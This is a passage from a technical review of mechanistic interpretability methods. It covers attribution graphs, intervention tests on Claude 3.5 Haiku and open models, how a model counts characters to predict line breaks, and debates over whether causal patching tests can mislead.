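To study a particular prompt, they also add the transcoder's error at each layer and position as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The adjusted model, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The outputs would match however poor the features were, because the error terms make up any difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

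An attribution graph shows this adjusted model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Errors have arrows going out but none coming in, so the explanation stops wherever a path traced back from the output reaches an error. The graph normally omits inactive features, even if their suppression was essential to the answer.

The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges entering each node and scale them to add up to 1. To measure a node's influence on the output, they multiply these shares along each path from the node to the output and add up the results. If a Texas feature supplies half the input of a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 40 per cent of the output's input, that path contributes 0.2 to the Texas feature's influence. The default settings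 keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of total influence, which removes about nine nodes in ten. For one acronym prompt, tightening the threshold from 95 to 80 per cent reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. The share of important nodes' input that the graph accounted for fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

### Checking a graph against the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by altering features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed, so the alteration cannot cause further changes within that range. They also freeze the attention patterns.

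This procedure makes some results almost inevitable. The edge from A to B already measures how much A's write direction adds to B's input, so reducing A will reduce B. If the range ends at the layer where B reads, this follows from arithmetic alone. Testing the later steps, where B is supposed to change C and C the output, is informative because the original model may not have those steps.

Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings. They also compared the overall patterns of change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer after an alteration, the patterns were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Short paths in these graphs are therefore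 more reliable than long ones.

Removing a feature is often not enough to change the model's answer, so the experimenters commonly set features to negative multiples of their original activity, or inserted new ones at more than their usual strength. They suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism, and the rest lies in errors or in features they missed. They also usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the size of an effect less informative than its direction.

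### From Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or used a memorised association between Dallas and Austin.

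Related features were grouped, and the groups labelled, before any interventions were run. In the resulting graph, Dallas features promote Texas features, which promote features for saying "Austin". Features for the word "capital" promote a more general group of features for saying the name of a capital, which also contributes to "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", alongside the two-step path through Texas.

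Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left Texas mostly intact. General damage to the model would probably not have produced two such different patterns.

Next, they found the corresponding features for California with a prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention on a two-step program, where inserting a different state should change the answer to that state's capital. The result is harder to explain as an effect of damage, but the California features might promote "Sacramento" in any context. Inserting them into a question about a state's largest city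 would help rule this out, because the model should then answer "Los Angeles" if they represent the state.

The best evidence that includes a success rate over many texts comes from poems. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced this partly to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues steered these features at the line break, the final word changed, but steering them at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. Since the model wrote the whole line after the change, some of the influence may have passed through the earlier words in the line.

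Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model does not always plan. They say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the mechanism. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The published examples are existence proofs, selected because the method worked on them.

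### Replications in open models

Other researchers have since used the Dallas prompt as a test case. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using a public cross-layer transcoder. An experienced person may need about two hours to interpret one graph, so they automated the grouping of features. They ran several related prompts, recorded where each feature was most active, and used fixed rules to sort the features into groups such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

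The rules placed 458 of the graph's 1,182 features in eight groups, which carried 53 per cent of the influence from the input tokens to the output. In a graph that people had labelled, five groups containing 21 features carried 30 per cent. Even in this favourable case, between about half and 70 per cent of the influence passed outside the labelled groups.

They then replaced the features for one state with those for another, while allowing attention to change. With Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources, swapping the automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states, and swapping the human-labelled groups did so for 38. Swapping random features, matched for number and layer, never produced Austin. Swapping the features with the most influence in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels, worked for at most six states, even with about 100 features per swap.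 The effect therefore depended on the content of the groups, not just the size of the disturbance.

Swaps succeeded for 72.8 per cent of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states. This count is generous because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. Changing all three kinds of feature was the best choice for only 15 per cent of pairs. The method also worked on most swaps between fictional characters and their authors, but much less often on company founders and painters. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified the variables of the underlying mechanism. They judged each swap by the answer, so the swaps test whole groups of features, not individual edges.

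A comparison with a known circuit gave more mixed results. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and gave it the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research had found MLP neurons in this model that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The replacement model matched 59 per cent of the original model's tokens, and the graph contained features that respond to large numbers in many contexts.

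But some of the most influential features promoted large years whatever the starting year was. One could favour 62 even after a starting year of 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14, and promoted years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire selected the features using a graph for a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined results from many prompts. This may explain part of the difference. Finding relevant features is evidently easier than reproducing another method's account of how the model divides up the task.

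Other groups have used the formula for edges with few changes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs, and defines an edge by the same match of write and read directions. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) prunes its graphs to the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95 per cent. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

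### Influence on where attention looks

An attribution graph computed with frozen attention patterns can show what a head copied but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an induction head attends to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt", but the graph only connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. For a multiple-choice question, a graph traced the answer "B" to the tokens around option B without showing how the model identified that option as correct.

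An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the reading position with a key from each position it might read. Each is a linear function of that position's residual stream, after normalisation, so features at both positions contribute. For source s at the reading position and source u at the earlier one, the contribution to the attention score is

a_s a_u × (**d**_sᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ **d**_u),

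where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. With activities of 2 and 3 and a match of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score, which multiplies the odds of attending to that position by about 20. Removing either feature takes away the whole 3. The influence therefore belongs to the pair, and dividing it between two separate arrows would be arbitrary.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and several heads may share one function. Ameisen and colleagues left the tracing of attention for future work. Liu and Deng partly address this by calculating how much each feature's write direction contributes to the next layer's queries and keys, and they find the largest contributions in the middle layers. Their calculation uses only the weights, so it shows which features could affect attention but not which pairs did so on a particular prompt.

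Birardi and Paulo left attention free during interventions, so their measured effects at least include changes in where the heads attend. An experimenter could run the same intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free, and treat the difference as the part of the effect that depends on those changes. This matters most for tasks in which attention is essential, such as keeping track of the length of a line.

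### Evidence for an edge, in order of strength

The table lists six kinds of evidence that feature s acts directly on feature t, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it removes | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The features are active together | Coincidence | The rate expected from each feature's frequency, and an untrained network |
| The write and read directions match | No direct route between them | Matches between random pairs of features, and a check that both are active on real text |
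| Altering s changes t | A common cause | An equally large alteration of another feature in the same layer |
| The change disappears when the direct path is blocked | An indirect route | Blocking a different path of similar strength |
| A counterfactual value of s produces the predicted output | General damage to the model | Unrelated values, and swaps that should leave the output unchanged |
| The prediction succeeds on unseen prompts | A result fitted to the chosen examples | Features, strengths and criteria fixed in advance, with every failure counted |

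**Co-activation.** If two features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, chance alone should make both active on about one token in 10,000. A much higher rate shows that they are related, but the text may activate both, since people often mention Dallas and Texas together. Comparison with an untrained network helps show how much of the pattern comes from the text, as it did for the hidden Markov models.

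**Matching weights.** A strong match shows that s can contribute to t's input, which co-activation cannot show. Choosing features by their edges also seems to work better in practice. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in image generators, reports an experiment on correcting a model's colour prior, its expectation about colour. In one model, features chosen from the graph corrected the prior more often than features chosen by co-activation and destroyed the object in the picture less often, though still in a third of cases. Because of interference, a match is most convincing when both features are active on the same real text and the resulting edge is large compared with the target's other inputs.

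Another test is to alter s while holding the text fixed, then look for a downstream change. This removes the common cause, since the words that might drive both features stay the same. In generated text, the experimenter must also force the tokens. The control must match the alteration closely. In three of their four subject areas, Birardi and Paulo found that random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, though the random features did not lead the model to any particular new answer. If they had measured only the loss of the original answer, the random features would have looked like the better explanation.

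Liu and Deng used a similar control for effects on the output. They removed features whose write directions favoured a coherent set of tokens, and compared the effect of each removal with that of removing another feature of matched size at the same position. Removing the coherent feature had the larger effect on its associated token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. A test of an edge would use the same design but measure the effect on the target feature.

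**Blocking the direct path.** Suppose that the source in the earlier numerical example also activates an intermediate feature, which adds 2 to the target's input. The experimenter can remove the source everywhere but restore its direct contribution at the point where the target reads it:

| Run | Direct from source | Through the intermediate feature | From other features | Target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
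| Intact | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Source removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source removed, direct contribution restored | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Removing the source feature lowers the target feature's input by 8. When the direct path is blocked from carrying that change, the input falls by only 2, so the direct path accounts for 6 of the 8. If the input had still fallen by 8, the influence would have been entirely indirect. Blocking another path with an edge of similar size should not have the same effect, unless that path also carries influence from the source.

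Whether an edge counts as direct depends partly on the dictionary. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven successive Copenhagen features when each layer had its own transcoder. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer, so a long chain became a direct edge. It also hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. A claim about a direct edge should therefore name the dictionary, and it is more convincing if the main connections also appear with another dictionary.

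An interchange intervention gives s a counterfactual value to test what the feature carries. For the edge from Dallas to Texas, one could replace the Dallas features with Oakland ones and check that California features replace the Texas ones and the answer becomes Sacramento. Inserting Houston features instead should leave the answer at Austin. Holding the Texas features fixed during the Oakland swap would then show how much of the change in the answer depends on them and how much comes through the shortcut.

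Such predictions can fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The features clearly affect the last digit, but the simple rule does not describe exactly how. It is best to test with feature values close to those the model normally produces, because a very strong intervention can activate a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use.

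**Unseen prompts.** A connection found on one prompt may matter only for that prompt or a few like it. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M predicts "to" in two ways. One feature responds to words that take an infinitive, and another responds to the objects of verbs or prepositions. Testing only one kind of sentence would give an incomplete account of the behaviour.

Some connections carry over to very different text. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in addition problems for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and it was also active in citations of scientific journals. One citation gave volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the addition rule requires. They chose this example after looking at where the feature was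 active. To estimate how often the rule holds, they would need to draw citations at random, fix the strength of the intervention beforehand and count how many predicted years change to the right digit.

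## Counting characters in a line: a counter without separate states

Emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed line width, so a language model trained on them has to predict line breaks as well as words. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. They began with an attribution graph and then worked out why the relevant attention heads attend to the tokens they do.

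Their main example is a text about chemical elements whose lines are limited to 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters, including the space, and bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

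### The counter a person would write

A hand-written counter would store the number of characters in the line so far, c, and the line width, w. Its rule for the count is

c_t = 0 if token t is a newline, and c_{t−1} + ℓ_t otherwise,

where ℓ_t is the number of characters in token t. It breaks the line if c_t + n > w, where n is the length of the next word with its space. If each word is one token, the counter runs as follows:

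| Word | Length with space | Count | Characters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 7 | 43 |
| with | 5 | 12 | 38 |
| atomic | 7 | 19 | 31 |
| number | 7 | 26 | 24 |
| 13, | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| also | 5 | 35 | 15 |
| called | 7 | 42 | 8 |

The counter is a finite automaton as long as the width has a maximum. With widths from 1 to 150 and counts from 0 to 150, it has 22,650 states, but one short rule describes them all.

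The counter needs the length of the next word, which has to come from the model's own prediction, and the line width, which has to come from earlier lines. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word would have brought it to 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate.

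A recurrent network can follow the counter's rule directly. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) describes a network that reads one character at a time. One of its memory cells starts at a high value after each newline and decreases with each character. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) also reports units that count the length of the input. Both papers identify these units from plots of their activity.

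### How the model represents the count

Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its line breaks and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

A dictionary of 10 million features includes ten that respond to different ranges of the character count. Two of these features are active on "called", one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count increases.

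They also averaged the activations in layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. The curve shows that the model does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear regression recovers the count with an R² of 0.985. Probes that had to choose among all 150 counts had a typical error of about five characters, so at this stage the model has a good but inexact estimate of the count.

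A curve is a compromise between two other ways of storing the count. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. Storing the count as a length along one direction would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Fitting the curve into six dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again.

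### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token carries an estimate of the width of the line it ends, on a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. A simplified version puts both numbers on a circle, with count i at angle iθ and width k at angle kθ. If the head rotates the count by a further dθ, the match between query and key is

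cos(θ(k − i − d)).

The match is highest when exactly d characters remain, whatever the line width. With d = 8, a count of 42 in a 50-character line and a count of 72 in an 80-character line both give the maximum. If the model stored each number as a length along one direction, the match would be proportional to i × k, so a count of 42 would give a higher match in an 80-character line than in a 50-character line, even though the longer line has 38 characters left.

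The model's weights fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe directions for counts with those for widths. In the residual stream, their cosine similarity was at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transformed them, the similarity rose to nearly 1 between each count and a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

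A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space, because its response is similar on either side of its peak. One head, for instance, gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model uses about three heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant distances.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near its end, the model represents the space left in the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. The two numbers therefore act as separate coordinates, and a flat boundary can divide the cases that need a line break from those that don't. If they lay along the same direction, adding them would give 17 both for a nine-character word with eight characters left and for an eight-character word with nine left, though only the first needs a line break.

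Gurnee and colleagues found such a boundary using average activations and tested it on real text. It separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors occur because the model predicts the next word incorrectly.

The attribution graph shows the same step in terms of features. Its most influential feature raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum". That feature's largest inputs come from a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching boundary. Other features suppress the newline when the next word just fits.

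The model does not appear to use the more thorough method of moving probability to the newline from every word that is too long. Its predictions at the end of a line differed considerably from its predictions for the same text without line breaks, even with the newline excluded. It remains unknown how the model handles words of several tokens, or several plausible words of different lengths.

### Changing the count inside the model

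Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve by ablating the directions that contain it in one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. They compared this with ablating the same number of random directions, so the result is good evidence that the curve's directions matter specifically for line breaks.

They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum example. For each activation a, they calculated

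a_patched = a − μ_42 + μ_c,

where μ_42 is the average activation for the true count and μ_c is the average for a new count c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the words "also" and "called". Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. In a similar experiment at the last word, changing the estimate of the characters remaining also changed the prediction.

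The substitution resembles an interchange intervention, and the hand-written counter predicts an exact cutoff for it. With a width of 50, "aluminum" fits for any inserted count up to 41, so the model should break the line at 42 or more. The model's estimate has some error, so a gradual change around that point is more realistic. Gurnee and colleagues report these substitutions for a single prompt, so the results do not give an interchange intervention accuracy across many texts.

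### Evidence from other models

The comparison with a stored length was tested more strongly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave the model prompts with two random strings of equal length (30, 40 or 50 characters) to see where it would end a third. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters.

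The model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the inserted length, almost as accurately as when the earlier strings really had that length. So the closing mark holds a target length that the model uses, as the newline does in Claude. Three attention heads read this length, and their queries and keys form curves with the same alignment and ringing.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the character count in several open models. Where a newline was correct, GPT-2 models predicted one only 12 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with up to 78 per cent for Gemma-2 models. Size alone evidently does not explain the ability, since Pythia-410m reached 64 per cent and the much larger GPT-2-XL only 20 per cent. T-Tech also found curves and features for ranges of counts, but in somewhat later layers than in Claude.

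T-Tech describes its probe results as correlational. The results also cannot show whether the model stored the character count or the number of characters left. Every line in the dataset had a width of 150 characters, so the number left was always about 150 minus the count.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues describe the mechanism both discretely, with the activities of the ten features giving the count, and continuously, with the count as a position on the curve. The two descriptions agree closely. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. When the count falls between two features, their relative strengths show how far along the curve it is.

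The ten features can't be treated as ten states of an automaton, because a transition rule needs more information than which feature is most active. Suppose that one state covers counts from 40 to 49. After a seven-character token, a count of 41 stays in that state but a count of 45 moves to the next one, so the current state and the next symbol don't determine the next state. Including the strengths of the features would supply the missing information, but then the states would no longer be separate. As with the beliefs about hidden Markov models, the continuous position holds information that a few discrete states would lose.

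These features depend less on the dictionary than the base64 features in the one-layer model did. Dictionaries of three sizes gave similar ranges of counts, possibly because the start of the line is a natural reference point. Some features still split. Among those active at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responds at every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and a third responds more strongly near the boundary. A state based on either of the last two would mix the count with the width.

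The discrete description is also more complicated. If there were ten features for widths and ten for counts, describing one boundary head would take up to 100 pairwise interactions, while the continuous description needs one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", meaning that the account in terms of features may be true but needlessly complicated.

The team nevertheless needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probes and patching without them and made little progress, because they did not yet distinguish the count from the width or know that the width was stored only at newlines. They found both quantities through the features. Researchers can also use the continuous description only where they know which number to look for. For steps that involve meaning, such as predicting "aluminum", the team relied entirely on features.

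### How the model computes the count

The hand-written counter adds one length at a time, but a single attention head could get the same total in parallel. In a simple construction from Gurnee and colleagues, the head gives each token since the newline a fixed share of its attention, α, and gives the newline the rest. Each of those tokens contributes its length to the output, and the newline contributes nothing. The newline has the same role as the padding token in the one-layer construction for parity. If α is 1/20, the seven words in the example give 42/20, or 2.1, which is proportional to the character count. With this α, the construction works only for lines of up to 20 tokens.

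The heads in Claude's first layer, layer 0, do something similar but less exact. They estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the newline by an average token length of about four characters, then correct for unusually short or long tokens. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the newline and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, its default estimate is about 40, which it lowers if the tokens it attends to are short and raises if they are long.

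Other heads cover different distances, so the heads' combined output is more accurate than any single head's. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Heads in layer 1 use both the rough estimates from layer 0 and token lengths. The researchers left the MLPs out of this analysis because attention affects the count about four times as much as they do.

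### States, transitions and reset

| Part | Hand-written counter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| State | A whole number | A position on a curve, with a typical error of about five characters in early layers |
| Transition | Adds the new token's length to the previous count | Several heads estimate the count from earlier tokens, and the next layer refines it |
| Reset | Sets the stored count to zero | Heads use the newline as the starting point for a new estimate |
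| Comparison | Subtracts the count from the width | Several heads respond to different distances from the end |

The model clearly has a variable that corresponds to the count, and changing it affects the output roughly as the counter requires. But the model cannot have computed the count through the counter's transition, which adds the tokens' lengths one after another. Heads in layer 0 read only the tokens' initial vectors, so the estimate at "called" cannot depend on an earlier estimate at "also". Layer 1 could read such earlier estimates, but only once, and after layer 1 the count is already accurate for lines much longer than two tokens.

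The reset also works through attention, and misleading text can disrupt it. In records of code changes, `@@` marks a place where a line count might restart. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the aluminum example without changing the line length, the model no longer predicted a newline next. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most lowered the newline's original probability of 0.79 only moderately, but a few, mainly symbols used in code, lowered it much more. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects.

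The heads whose attention `@@` diverted normally attend from one newline to the previous one, so the symbols may have disturbed the estimate of the line width more than the character count in the current line.

### Testing whether earlier counts matter

The network is not deep enough for a full chain of additions, but layer 1 might still partly update the count from an earlier one. The published substitution cannot show whether it does, because it changed the counts at "also" and "called" together. The researchers set the count at "also" six characters below the one at "called" to keep them consistent.

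A decisive experiment would change the count at one earlier word and leave the tokens and all other positions alone. For example, one could lower the count at "number" from 26 to 16 after layer 0, then let the rest of the model run and read the later counts with probes:

| Word | If each count comes from the previous one | If the model recomputes it from tokens |
|---|---|---|
| number (edited) | 16 | 16 |
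| 13, | 20 | 30 |
| also | 25 | 35 |
| called | 32 | 42 |
| Next token | aluminum | newline |

A count of 40 at "called" would suggest that layer 1 gives the earlier estimate some weight. The experimenter should repeat the edit in each early layer, since later heads might read the edited count even if layer 1 does not. The experimenter should also try editing the information about the length of "number" instead of the count. That should change the later counts under either account, so it would show whether the probes can detect an edit of this size.

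Experiments on other counting tasks show that this kind of test can work. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked six open models to count identical items. When they replaced the internal states of the last few items with those from another sequence, the models continued from the other sequence's count, although the tokens stayed the same. A model that recounted every token would not have picked up the whole count from a few positions. Changing the count readable from the internal states had no effect when done only at the prompt's final token, but it changed the answer in three of the models when done across the items' positions. These items have no newline among them to count from, so models may use a different method for them than for characters in a line.

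*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests a counter while a model writes out the items it has found. The researchers moved the state of item k to the position of item k − 1. The model then skipped ahead to item k + 1 in 24 of 30 trials with a Qwen model and 21 of 30 with a Gemma model. When they reinserted each position's own state, this happened in 0 and 2 trials. So the stored state determines which item comes next, as it should in an automaton. The model writes one item at a time, so generation provides the step-by-step loop that is missing when Claude reads a line in a single pass.

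## Causal tests that pass when the mechanism is absent

The experiments on stored counts replace part of a network's internal state and check whether the answer changes as it would if the network used a counter. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the network normally uses the part that the experiment replaced, because some tests of this kind also succeed on networks that normally work in another way, and even on networks with random weights.

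### A patch that opens an unused path

Replacing all the activations at one position is a crude test, so researchers often patch only one direction within them. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the patched activation is

a_patched = a_base + ((a_source − a_base) · v) v.

The patch gives the base run the source's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network that copies a number to show how such a patch can mislead. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit is disconnected because its weight to the output is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is 0 on every input, so only the third unit carries x to the output.

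Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and v is (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first two units.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base, patched along v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two inputs differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each, and the second unit's weight doubles its 2 to 4. The output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had replaced the stored number, but the third unit still holds 1.

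Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the answer is the name that occurs only once. According to an earlier analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two name positions to avoid, and heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained one direction in that MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, to change the answer as much as possible when patched.

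The table shows what share of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

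In the MLP, most of the effect came from combining a disconnected part with a dormant one, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. An MLP allows many such combinations. This one converts 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

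The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. The researchers consider patches there less prone to this problem because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through the residual stream. But no part of the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so they had to define "disconnected" relative to three attention heads that use the signal.

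They also found directions in the MLPs of a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that could change a fact, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts by changing layers that did not seem to store them.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test would also reject directions that a network uses. In the copying network, the third unit carries the number. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the second part has no effect on the output. Patching with only the first part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 per cent of the effect disappears.

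This calculation depends on leaving the second part shorter than length 1. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it. In this network, rescaling makes the patched output exactly 5, which removes the discrepancy, although they expect rescaling to make it larger. The same happens with the misleading direction, because the network has a single output and both directions point the same way once the disconnected part is gone. The copying network therefore cannot show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that it does.

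Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to how Makelov and colleagues measured success. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues would interpret an interchange intervention accuracy this low as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove half of a very weak preference without changing any answer, such as by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025.

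However, GPT-2 strongly favoured the correct name, by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7 per cent of that preference on the logit scale reduces the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size matters because a circuit often spreads one signal over several components. Still, an experimenter who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected this direction without a further test.

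In the experiment on facts, the answers did change, but Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The simplest program that fits such a result is "return the source's answer", which says nothing about how a model recalls facts. (For the sentences about names, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names, places and sentence templates.)

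The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the copying network's coordinates could make the misleading direction and the third unit exchange roles. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. They also think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a real copy of the signal and a second copy that cancels it. On either view, a successful patch shows what the network can be made to do, which doesn't by itself establish that it runs an automaton when nobody intervenes.

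### When the alignment map does the computing

The patches above use a straight line through the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines the case where the alignment map can be any reversible function. The experimenter applies the map to a layer's activations, replaces the coordinates that supposedly hold a variable, applies the map in reverse and lets the network continue.

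The researchers prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations always identify the input, and the map can compute the algorithm's variables from it. Another is that the activations at a layer can produce every possible output, so after any swap, the reversed map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts.

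For example, suppose a network has memorised the parity of each of the eight strings of three binary symbols. It gives each string its own row number from 1 to 8, in no particular order, and looks up the answer in that row. It never computes the state after two symbols, which is their parity. But a reversible map can still translate each row number into the first symbol, the parity of the first two symbols, and the third symbol.

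With the base string 1 0 1 and the source string 1 1 0, a swap of the middle value proceeds as follows:

| Step | First symbol | Parity of first two | Third symbol | Row belongs to | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | odd | 1 | 1 0 1 | even |
| Source | 1 | even | 0 | 1 1 0 | even |
| Base after the swap | 1 | even | 1 | 1 1 1 | odd |

The parity machine also goes from even to odd on the symbol 1, so the network passes, as it does for all 64 pairs of strings. The network provides only a different number for each string and the right final answers, while the map computes the intermediate parity. Putnam's objection concerned labels for states that actually occurred, but this map also gives the right result for counterfactual swaps.

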